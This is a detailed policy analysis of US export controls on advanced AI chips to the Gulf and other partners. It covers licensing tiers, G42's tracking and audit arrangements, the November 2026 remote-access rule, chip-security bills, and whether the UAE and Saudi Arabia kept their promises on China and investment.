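India has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018. Its buyers lost their easy access to AI chips on paper when the AI Diffusion Rule put the country in the middle tier, and regained it when BIS stopped enforcing that rule. In February 2025 the two governments promised a joint plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. A year later, in a joint statement on trade, they said they would greatly increase trade in AI chips and cooperate on export controls. India did not need a licence, however, so the United States could not have traded one for that cooperation.

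The same is true of the three allies that signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States in autumn 2025. Britain signed in September, and Japan and South Korea signed in late October. All three documents are memorandums of understanding on general cooperation, with no legal force. They cover joint research, standards, AI exports and other technologies such as quantum computing, and include general language on keeping technology secure.

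South Korea's case shows that a US ally has little need to bargain for chips. Two days after its government signed its agreement, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean state and to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai, over seven times Humain's limit. That year, South Korea and Japan promised to invest $350 billion and $550 billion in the United States, but they were bargaining over tariffs.

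### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create this programme in July 2025, in an executive order on exporting the "American AI technology stack". The stack is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips and servers to models, security measures and applications. Groups of American companies propose a complete package and name the countries they want to sell it to. If Commerce selects a proposal, the government can support it with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

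The programme promotes sales, but companies in it must still follow the export controls, so a package for Saudi Arabia would still need BIS's permission for the chips. The programme adds a commercial way to keep Chinese suppliers out, because a country that buys its chips, cloud and models together from American companies has less reason to buy from Huawei. G42, by contrast, had already installed Huawei's equipment and had to remove it.

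Chavez saw the order as part of a strategy that relied on safeguards and enforceable oversight, but found large gaps in how the oversight would work. Soliman wanted the Gulf authorisations to be a "plug-and-play" model for other states in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia. Commerce would first have to publish the conditions so that those states could copy them.

### Proposals to make agreements and investment a condition

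Under the AI Diffusion Rule, governments could double their chip quota by signing an agreement with the United States. This was the first general offer of more chips in return for a commitment between governments. The rule never required foreign buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that the Trump administration was considering a draft under which countries that wanted 200,000 chips or more might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. For 100,000 chips or more, the American government and the buyer's would have had to agree security assurances, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that summarised the Reuters report.

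The market research firm TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that the higher threshold applied when one company would own more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country. The host government would then have to take part in the approval, and only allies could qualify. In this account, the ally had to offer both strict security commitments and "matching" investment, whereas Reuters described a choice between the two. The rule was still a draft, so both reports may have been right about different versions of it.

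Few projects would have reached the higher threshold. TrendForce compared it with the British company Nscale's plan to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips across four sites in the United States and Europe. The threshold mattered more in the Gulf, where Humain planned to build more capacity for xAI alone than the roughly 400 megawatts that 200,000 GB300s would need at 2 kilowatts per chip.

The draft would have turned something like the UAE's promise to match its data centres with American ones into a general rule. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* argued that this would in effect have doubled the price of the chips, but that assumes a dollar invested in America for every dollar spent abroad, and the draft did not set a ratio. The foreign investor would also have owned a share of a working data centre, so the money would not have been a fee. Still, the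 buyer would have needed the money up front, which a rich state with a sovereign wealth fund could raise much more easily than Armenia.

Commerce withdrew the draft the same month but was still working on other rules. Buyers who need a licence therefore kept negotiating case by case, with investment as an informal condition.

### The offers compared

| Partner | What it receives | Promises on China and security | Promises on investment or purchases | Text public? | Binding? |
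|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Chips without a licence for approved entities since July 2026 | Measures against diversion and stricter customer checks; G42 gave up Chinese equipment | More than $1 trillion; matching data centres in the United States | In part | The export rule is law; the wider promises have no visible means of enforcement |
| Saudi Arabia | Licences for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | No Huawei purchases by Humain; unpublished security and reporting conditions | Almost $1 trillion | Only summaries | Licence conditions are; the status of the partnership is unclear |
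| Qatar | AI cooperation; chips still need a licence | Shared aims on protecting sensitive technology | None reported in the declaration | Official summary | Apparently not |
| Malaysia | A revised tariff rate; possible credit in licensing decisions | Alignment with all US export controls | About $70 billion over ten years | Yes | Yes, once in force |
| Armenia and Kazakhstan | Nvidia chips, subject to a US licence | Any licence conditions are confidential | Kazakhstan: up to $2 billion of chips | Not the licence terms | Licence conditions are |
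| India | More trade in chips, with no licence needed | Cooperation on export controls | $500 billion of American goods over five years | Yes | No |
| Britain, Japan and South Korea | Technology cooperation, with no licence needed for chips | General cooperation on security | Japan $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion, under tariff deals | Yes | No |

### Why the terms differ

What a country has been offered depends more on its place in the US export groups than on any other single factor, because Washington can offer access only to a state whose access it restricts. Political closeness to the United States is at best a rough guide to a country's group. India has no defence treaty with the United States but belongs to group A:5, while Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement in 2025 and its buyers still need licences.

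Among the states that need a licence, wealthy ones have an advantage. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could afford the chips, and each could talk of investing around a trillion dollars, which gave the White House something to announce. They also have energy and land, which matter to American companies that struggle to find enough electricity for data centres at home. The Saudi government presented both as the kingdom's contribution to the partnership. Saudi Arabia offers much the same as the UAE in these respects but has received less. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) notes that the UAE was the first Arab country to enter A:5. The difference may come from the UAE's vocal support for the war against Iran, which BIS cited, and from G42's two-year head start in leaving China.

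A partner's ties to China affect the type of promise it makes more than the size of its reward. American officials asked G42 to undo existing partnerships. Because Humain was new, they could accept its promise about future purchases. Malaysia depends heavily on trade with China and describes itself as neutral, so the United States wrote the commitment into a treaty that binds the whole state.

### Who has asked for the UAE's new status?

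Just Security predicted in July 2026 that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states "will no doubt seek a similar arrangement", since one state's concession gives its neighbours a reason to ask. The article did not report a request from any of them, but governments often make such requests in private, so some may have gone unreported.

The new status would help Israel mainly with military and space technology, because Israel is in Group A:6, which already exempted its buyers from the 2023 licence requirement for AI chips. Saudi Arabia and Qatar would gain more on chips, but only if BIS also put their companies on a list of approved entities, as it did with G42.

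## How can Washington check who holds and uses the chips?

American officials can check fairly easily whether large numbers of chips are still in the UAE, but finding out who is using them is much harder. Since 19 November 2026, operators anywhere have needed a US licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, and they have to investigate their customers to comply. But the July 2026 rule that let G42 receive chips without a licence did not require the company to admit inspectors or report on its users.

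G42 has promised more than that rule requires, including a system that would use cryptography to track work on its chips. The public evidence for this system comes from G42 and from Emirati and American officials who support the partnership.

### Three risks, three kinds of evidence

An inspector can detect diversion by comparing the serial numbers of the chips in a data centre with the sales records. A signal from the chip may also reveal it.

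An operator can rent computing power to a barred user without moving any chips. The user connects over a network, perhaps through an intermediary that is not on any blacklist. Detecting this requires identifying the real customer.

An intruder, or an employee with the right access, can steal model weights without changing the chips or the customer list. The thief copies the files of a model that an American company keeps in the data centre and can then run the model elsewhere. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary storage drives. The useful evidence of such a theft is a record of who had access to the files and what data left the building.

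| Check | What it observes | Who sees the data | Required of G42 in December 2026? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American operator | Accounts, payments, network traffic, condition of the machines | The operator; US authorities if they demand it | No | Customers with a false identity; sites that G42 runs itself |
| Customer screening | Identity and ownership of customers | The operator | Yes, to comply with the November 2026 rule | Well-disguised intermediaries |
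| Visits by US export control officers | Chips present on the day | BIS | The July 2026 rule sets no schedule of visits | Remote users; copied weights; changes between visits |
| Audits under the Regulated Technology Environment | Access controls, staff vetting, activity logs | Auditors and, according to the UAE, both governments | Not under the July 2026 rule | Hard to judge without the published standard |
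| Chip location verification | Approximate position of each chip | Depends on the design | No | Remote users; copied weights |
| G42's Common Operating Picture | Location, control and use of G42's chips | "US partners", with no agency named | No, it is voluntary | Customers with a false identity; chips outside the system |

### American companies as operators

An operator opens accounts for customers, bills them and maintains the machines, so it would normally notice if hundreds of chips disappeared. If the operator is American, US authorities can demand its records and prosecute it in the United States. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, are due to run Stargate UAE.

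This is probably the best protection against diversion, but until recently it did little about rentals. BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, a view it reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. So although the law was easier to enforce when the operator was American, that operator could still rent chips abroad to a Chinese company unless a licence condition or a rule on prohibited uses prevented it.

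The check is also missing where G42 runs the chips itself. In October 2025 a G42 spokesman told Semafor that the company had the protocols to house and own the most advanced chips safely. Since July it has been able to buy them without an American operator.

### What customer screening can establish

Screening starts with a customer's name and address and should go on to its owners, because a company registered in Singapore or Dubai may belong to a Chinese parent. The November rule requires data centres to check for direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

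The operator checks its customers and keeps the results. BIS learns about a suspicious customer only if it asks the operator, or if the operator or another source reports the customer. A customer can also pass the checks honestly and later resell its computing power, so one check at the start of a contract is not enough.

BIS has asked for more in other programmes. In October 2024 it created an authorisation that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without individual licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and security measures, and that the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe. G42's approval in July 2026 gave it a similar exemption, but BIS published no comparable review of its customers.

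The January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China is also stricter here. BIS can consider licences case by case if exporters meet conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, and verify limits on the transfer of model weights, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations. Although a sale to China carries a greater risk than one to the UAE, the rule shows that BIS can demand the names of remote users.

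### Is it enough to count the racks?

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI when the Gulf deals were made, argued in 2025 that critics exaggerated the danger of smuggling. He pointed out that advanced chips come in server racks about eight feet tall that weigh around two tons, so an American inspector could visit a data centre and count them.

This is a good argument when the diversion is large. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72. The 35,000 chips that Commerce authorised for G42 in November 2025 would fill about 490 racks, which a small team could count in a day. The inspectors would also have to open some racks and check serial numbers, because parts could be missing. They would need to return, too, because chips could be moved after the count.

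Critics reply that counting the racks does not show who is using them. BIS now requires a licence when a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 200 GB300s, or fewer than three racks. G42 could rent out three of its 490 racks without a licence, and an inspector would still count 490. Counting would also not show whether anyone had stolen model weights.

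BIS would also need enough staff to count the chips, and it has few enforcement officials abroad. Its export control officers visit foreign buyers to check that goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. In the UAE, they also help to stop illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's ports and other transport links, according to the Federal Register notice of July 2026. These duties are broad, and the UAE is one of the world's busiest trading hubs.

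### Audits under the Regulated Technology Environment

G42 says its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) consists mainly of physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of controlled equipment from other systems. It also says the two governments guided the design. Of the arrangements in the UAE, the RTE is the most directly relevant to the theft of model weights, because a thief would have to get past the access controls and avoid leaving a trace in the logs.

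G42 calls the RTE a "gold standard" and says its controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that US federal agencies use. Aligning with principles is a weaker claim than passing an assessment. The catalogue has different sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance, and G42 does not say which set it has adopted.

The public still doesn't know who carries out the audits that the UAE's ambassador promised in 2025, how often the auditors visit, whether they arrive unannounced, or what they have found. The State Department has confirmed that the RTE is operating but has not published an assessment of its security.

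Outsiders have had a limited look at the controls. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes a tour of a G42 data centre, where G42 and Microsoft representatives told researchers that the controls matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but they left open whether such controls, in the UAE or the United States, would be sufficient against state-backed hackers. Because this doubt applies equally to both countries, it is a reason to improve security everywhere and not only a reason to distrust G42.

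### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location verification would let officials check for diversion without sending an inspector to every site. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

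A reply showing that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of a server in Abu Dhabi would be enough to show that the chip is not in China, but not that it is still in the UAE, because parts of Iran are also within that distance. More servers and faster replies would narrow the area. Ordinary network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, and a chip that is switched off doesn't reply at all. A missing reply therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling.

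The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who has worked on the technical details, says that Nvidia's representatives said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

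Foster supports the bill that would require tracking, and is the only source for Nvidia's private view. But the basic method is simple, and the remaining difficulties are mostly reliability, cost and tampering.

### G42's Common Operating Picture

G42 says its Common Operating Picture will give continuous, verifiable information on where its advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The company also intends to track the use of computing power cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and produces. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* presents the system as an alternative to periodic audits.

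It is not clear how much of the system exists. *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a November 2025 G42 press release carried by AAP, said that the licensing of G42's chips "builds on a common operating picture". A later G42 announcement, which dates from 2026 because it refers to the UAE's membership of Pax Silica, declared only an "intent to develop and implement" the framework. In March 2026 the State Department said that G42 and its partners were exploring the idea. The UAE Embassy now says that G42 is "piloting" it. The November release may have meant a shared understanding between the governments, with the technical system still to be built.

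Some accounts of the COP are also more cautious than others. The embassy says it gives "US partners" a real-time view of the chips and tracks every token and workload. But the embassy also quotes Jacob Helberg of the State Department as saying that G42 agreed to build something that "could allow" American policymakers to see that nobody was using its clusters improperly. Helberg also told a House committee that the platform uses "cryptography and end-user verification in order to track every token". No independent engineer has published a test of the platform, and neither G42 nor the embassy names an American agency that receives the data.

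Cryptography could do part of this job well. A chip can sign a record of its work with a secret key, so that an outsider can tell which chip made the record and whether anyone has altered it since. This would make it hard for G42 to rewrite its logs after a complaint. However, a valid signature does not prove that the customer named in the record is the real user, so the user verification Helberg mentioned matters as much as the cryptography. The records also would not cover any chip that G42 had left out of the system. American officials would still need their own list of the chips G42 had bought, and they would need to visit occasionally to compare it with the machines.

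The token count is also limited because it shows how much a customer used a language model but not for what purpose. To learn the purpose, G42 would have to record or analyse what customers were doing. Banks, hospitals and foreign governments might object if American officials could see the results, and G42 has not explained how it would handle this. Such records could also help to enforce safety rules on AI models, but G42 describes them only as a way to prove authorised use.

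If the COP worked as the embassy describes, it would provide better information on remote users than any inspection. For now it is a voluntary project at one company, and G42 would be building the system that monitors its own operations. American officials would need to test the system themselves, and to rely on it, BIS would need to make it a condition of G42's approval.

### How the limits on remote access changed

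Before July 2026, the US government limited remote access through the conditions of individual licences. Microsoft's 2024 licence, for example, banned training models for embargoed countries. Commerce did not publish the conditions it set for G42 in November 2025, so it is not publicly known whether they restricted remote customers.

The July rule removed the licence requirement for approved entities, and such conditions are usually set in the licence. The rule does require all "end users" of the chips to be on the approved list, but this probably didn't exclude outside cloud customers, because they never receive the chips. So until 19 November, no published US export rule appears to have stopped G42 from renting chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work. G42's contract with Microsoft did contain restrictions, and there is no public evidence that G42 took on such customers.

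BIS closed most of this gap on 19 November. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" instead of the older rules' "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

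The licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world that serve customers headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or customers whose ultimate parent is in one. BIS reviews applications case by case. An operator that starts serving such customers later must also get a licence, even if it received the chips legally for another purpose. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue serving them.

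These requirements should apply to G42 and the other approved entities in the UAE, because BIS placed the requirements among its rules on prohibited uses and users. Under the earlier July notice, approval does not override those rules.

The new rule is broader than the 2024 licence conditions reported for Microsoft because it covers computing power for running models as well as training them, and it binds operators that never applied for a licence. But it is also narrower, because it applies only above a threshold of 12 million units. That is roughly a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's estimate. A Chinese developer that stayed below the threshold would take about ten times as long over a training run of that size, but it could still adapt an existing model or offer one to many users.

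Operators cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's work among several of their own sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as one system. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster calls the counting method a key issue for companies to raise with BIS before comments close on 19 January 2027.

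The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS considers these less dangerous. But the same chips can run a recommender system one day and train a language model the next, so an operator that relies on the exemption will have to keep checking how its customer uses them.

BIS also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The UAE gained its favoured status only in July, so it has a clear reason to help with enforcement. However, the rule did not restore the other conditions a licence could include, such as limits on staff, regular reports to BIS and security standards for model weights.

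The legal basis for BIS's action may be tested. Morrison Foerster finds that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. BIS controls the movement and use of goods, and it has never fully abandoned its view that cloud computing is not an export. A statute would provide a firmer legal basis. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but BIS acted before Congress had enacted it.

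### Chip-security bills in Congress

In December 2026 Congress was close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three export control bills that lawmakers want to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported the plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which deals with chip-making equipment.

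Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill. As of 4 December they had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of passing.

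The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. It would cover the UAE because it applies to exports to any foreign country, with or without a licence. Commerce could choose periodic inspections or statements from companies instead of a tracking signal, and it could require only techniques that were feasible when the law passed.

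In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that periodic inspections may be too predictable, since a buyer who knows when auditors are coming could hide a problem before they arrive. Rehman writes as a layperson, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address it by making some visits unannounced.

The timing limits what the bill could do in Abu Dhabi. If it became law in December 2026 and Commerce used the full year, the requirement would begin around December 2027, eight months after G42's current approval expires. The committee's text applies to chips that are exported or transferred, so chips already installed in the UAE might never need the mechanism. The bill is about diversion, so even a perfect location signal would leave American officials dependent on operators to learn who was using the chips.

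## Have the partners kept their promises on Chinese technology and on investment?

As far as outsiders can tell, G42 has removed its Chinese equipment. It also gave up its Chinese shareholdings, but a company in the same royal business group took them over. The Emirati and Saudi governments still use Chinese cloud services, and neither has publicly promised to stop. The UAE has invested in the United States, but no official count shows how much of its $1.4 trillion pledge it has delivered or whether it is matching its own data centres with American ones.

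| Promise | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| G42 removes Chinese hardware | Kept, on the available evidence | Microsoft staff saw some of the removal; nobody has published an inventory |
| G42 gives up its Chinese holdings | Partly | They left G42 but stayed under Sheikh Tahnoon's control |
| Humain buys nothing from Huawei | Cannot be checked | Its purchases and its reports to BIS are not public |
| The UAE invests $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years | Cannot be checked | The published totals mix investments with purchases and American spending in the UAE |
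| The UAE matches its data centres with American ones | Cannot be checked | The promise has no deadline, unit of measurement or list of projects |

### The Huawei equipment

The best evidence comes from American researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024. CSIS reported that a G42 representative told them the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, some of it from Huawei. G42 also admitted that much of this equipment had already lost a good deal of its value, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

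Microsoft says its staff visited G42's sites and watched some of the removal. It has an interest in the story, because it is a shareholder in G42 and was seeking chip licences at the time, but inventing the visits would have been a serious legal and political risk. The visits show that G42 removed equipment at the sites Microsoft saw, though not that every site was clear.

CSIS researchers found it odd that China had not complained in public, since it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps. They wondered whether Beijing and Abu Dhabi had a quiet agreement. A simpler possibility is that Huawei still had other large customers in the UAE and could have lost them too in a public quarrel.

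### The missile allegation

The most serious report about G42 and Huawei since the promise concerns events before it. In October 2025, the Financial Times' *China upgraded missiles using UAE technology, Biden spies said* (Sevastopulo, 2025) described American intelligence from 2022. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the article, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the intelligence indicated that G42 had provided technology to Huawei and that China's military had used it to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. Two people said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight.

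Sevastopulo could not establish whether G42 knew how the technology would be used, and found no evidence that the transfer would have broken any law. G42 called the suggestion that it might have leaked technology to Huawei "factually baseless", and Huawei said the claim was "entirely untrue".

The report concerns events in 2022, so even if it is right, G42 did not break the promise it made in 2023. The allegation still bears on how far to trust the company, because American officials feared this kind of leak. In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed but wanted the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Less than four weeks later, the Commerce Department authorised G42's 35,000 chips.

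Some members of Congress have since overstated the allegation. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* states that intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology" that improved Chinese missiles. Neither Middle East Eye nor FDD describes the technology as American. The difference matters because transferring controlled American technology without a licence could have been illegal.

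### Where G42's Chinese shares went

A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company had "willingly" sold its passive investments in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. xFusion, a server maker, and Honor, a phone maker, are former Huawei businesses.

Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* reported in July 2024 that Lunate had taken over management of 42XFund, G42's $10 billion investment arm. The fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. This is hard to reconcile with G42's claim in February that it had sold all its Chinese investments, unless G42 meant that it had handed over the fund or was about to.

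Lunate is part of International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of the conglomerate and is also G42's parent company. The shares therefore moved from one of the sheikh's businesses to another.

The transfer helped if American officials mainly wanted G42's managers to have no financial stake in Chinese technology companies, although the chairman still had an interest. It did nothing to stop Emirati money from supporting those companies, if that was the officials' aim. CSIS fairly described it as "more of a reorganization than true divestment".

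G42 may nevertheless have done what it agreed to do. The 2023 understanding with BIS is secret, and Bloomberg found it unclear what the company had promised about its Chinese assets. The Senate Democrats cite Bloomberg's article when they write that G42 reportedly tried to obscure its ties to Beijing. Bloomberg questioned whether the transfer honoured the spirit of the deal but didn't report a motive.

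In 2025 Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* still described the assets as under Sheikh Tahnoon's control, and there is no public sign that Lunate has sold them since. CSIS also noted that Lunate offers an exchange-traded fund with more than a quarter of its money in Alibaba. This is weaker evidence, because such a fund tracks a stock index and holds the shares for its investors.

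The Trump administration seems relaxed about the sheikh's links to ByteDance. In January 2026 MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, took a 15 percent stake in the joint venture that runs TikTok's American business. The sale, which needed the US government's approval, was meant to remove the app from Chinese control.

### Chinese suppliers to the Gulf governments

G42 made its promises as a company, and the Gulf states' ties to Chinese technology are much more extensive. Lawfare reported in 2025 that TAMM, an Emirati platform for government services, relied on Tencent Cloud, and that Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a big-data platform in Riyadh. In 2024 the venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco took part in a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, though Lawfare doesn't give Aramco's share.

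The Emirati state telecoms company, e&, works with both Chinese and American companies. In February 2024 it signed a memorandum with Huawei on making its networks and data centres more energy-efficient. That October it announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon Web Services. As of 2021, according to CSIS, e& also held 40 percent of Khazna, which builds data centres for Microsoft. CSIS researchers could not tell from public statements whether Huawei's work would affect American-run facilities.

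Two years after Microsoft invested in G42, Chinese technology had not been generally removed from the Gulf. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (June 2026) reported that Chinese infrastructure was still operating across the region. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent had spent almost a decade building data centres, running telecoms networks and selling AI tools to governments in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain.

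None of this breaks a published promise. Biden administration officials said in 2024 that the UAE had signalled it was willing to replace Chinese telecoms equipment, but the Emirati government never published such a commitment, and The Week's account suggests that little came of it. Humain's assurance about Huawei doesn't bind Saudi ministries.

The security risk also varies with the service. If Tencent hosts a website for residents' permit applications, it gains no access to G42's chips. A Chinese supplier working on the network that connects an American-run data centre would be more serious. Lawfare therefore suggested targeted demands, such as replacing Chinese cloud providers in strategic areas, rather than a complete break, which it called unrealistic.

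### Leaving China in AI only

Emirati officials have said openly that they offered to decouple from China only in sensitive technology. One told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for such technology, but only "in that isolated part of our economy". Another called a complete break with China "anathema" to the country's policymakers. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, made the same distinction in June 2024 when he predicted "complete alignment" with the United States on AI.

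The UAE has an economic reason to maintain ties with China, its largest trading partner. The Emirati government valued their non-oil trade at $82 billion in 2023, a third more than in 2021. CSIS pointed out that the United States also trades heavily with China while restricting particular technologies. In *Silicon Sandstorms*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Feakin observed that many Gulf governments still preferred balancing the two powers to choosing between them.

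An official in Abu Dhabi complained that Washington made its demands clear to individual companies but never to the country, so the Emirati government hesitated to go further without knowing what would earn it a better export status. A G42 executive said that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser controls.

These arguments are reasonable, but the officials were talking to visitors from Washington whom they wanted to win over, and the UAE's embassy had suggested some of the meetings. The complaint about export status is also out of date, because the UAE joined Country Group A:5 in July 2026. The official had said this status would encourage further steps, but Washington granted it without any public commitment from the UAE to do more about Chinese technology at e& or in government offices.

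The harder problem is deciding which technologies count as part of AI. AI services depend on cloud software and telecoms networks, and Chinese companies remain active in both fields in the Gulf. A government can keep Huawei out of its AI data centres and still depend on it for the networks that connect them.

### The warnings from Washington

American intelligence agencies have also worried about the UAE's military ties to China. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected had a military purpose, according to Middle East Eye. Leaked intelligence from 2023 suggested construction had continued. The UAE and Chinese air forces also trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024. After the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025, a former senior US official told Middle East Eye, "I don't think the UAE is going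 to be loyal to the US."

After the July 2026 easing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Howard Lutnick on 5 August that the administration had reportedly overruled Commerce staff, who had warned that the technology could be diverted to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that intercepted communications showed China was aiming to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms.

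The intercepts, as Warren describes them, are evidence of what China wanted. They don't show that G42 cooperated, or that China tried this after G42 began to cut its ties. The staff's analysis is not public either. It may rest on new information about G42, or on smugglers' long history of rerouting controlled goods through the UAE, which Warren also mentions.

Some of the congressional material needs checking against the record. The figures of 500,000 chips, with 100,000 for G42, come from the unpublished draft of May 2025, but House Oversight Democrats wrote in a letter that Sheikh Tahnoon had secured American approval for a sale on those terms.

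### How much of the $1.4 trillion is visible?

In March 2025, two months before the May framework, the UAE announced that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. The pledge covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, so most of it was not meant for data centres.

The fullest public tally comes from a lobby group for companies that do business between the two countries. U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026) counts more than $100 billion in "investments, purchases, and deals" in the year after President Trump's visit. It doesn't show which items make up this total, and many on its list are not Emirati investments in the United States:

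| Item on the council's list | Stated value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing aircraft for Emirates, Etihad and Flydubai | $65.5 billion | Purchases of American goods |
| Oil and gas production with ExxonMobil, Occidental and EOG | $60 billion | Projects in the UAE |
| Microsoft's programme for 2023–2029 | $15.2 billion | American spending in the UAE |
| Aligned Data Centers | About $40 billion | Takeover of an American company by a group that includes MGX |
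| Aluminium smelter in Oklahoma | $4 billion | New factory in the United States |
| Traverse Midstream | $2.25 billion | Purchase of existing pipeline interests in the United States |

The first three rows add up to about $141 billion, more than the headline figure, and none of it is Emirati investment in the United States. The council describes the $1.4 trillion investment pledge as covering purchases from the United States as well as investments there. If the UAE uses the same definition, its airlines' aircraft purchases would count towards the pledge.

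Several projects also began before the pledge. MGX helped to buy Aligned through an investment partnership it launched with BlackRock, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners in September 2024. MGX joined OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States in January 2025. Microsoft's programme in the UAE dates from 2023. These plans can't be credited to the pledge, even if the money was spent later.

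The same problem is larger in energy. XRG, the international arm of Abu Dhabi's state oil company, supports a plan to expand Emirati energy investments in the United States from $85 billion to about $440 billion by 2035. Only the $355 billion increase would be new, which would be a quarter of the $1.4 trillion, and most of that increase is still only planned.

In its July 2026 rule, the US government valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, Freifeld reported. That total includes assets Emirati investors bought long before the pledge, so it doesn't show how much they have added since.

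The council's list includes $100 million that a fund called the Aqua1 Foundation invested in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. This is technically an investment in an American business, but it has little to do with the factories and data centres that the pledge was supposed to bring.

The UAE has until 2035 to fulfill its investment pledge, so it has not broken it. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council says that the Emirati leadership reaffirmed the full amount after the Iran war began, and the council counts ten new commercial agreements in the first months of 2026. But the record doesn't support the council's claim that the pledge is "firmly on track". Supporting that claim would require a list of completed Emirati investments, with the Emirati share of each and the date of the original decision.

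### The matching data centres

In May 2025, the UAE promised to match its own data centres with American ones, although The Jerusalem Post presented the promise as given in exchange for the July 2026 easing.

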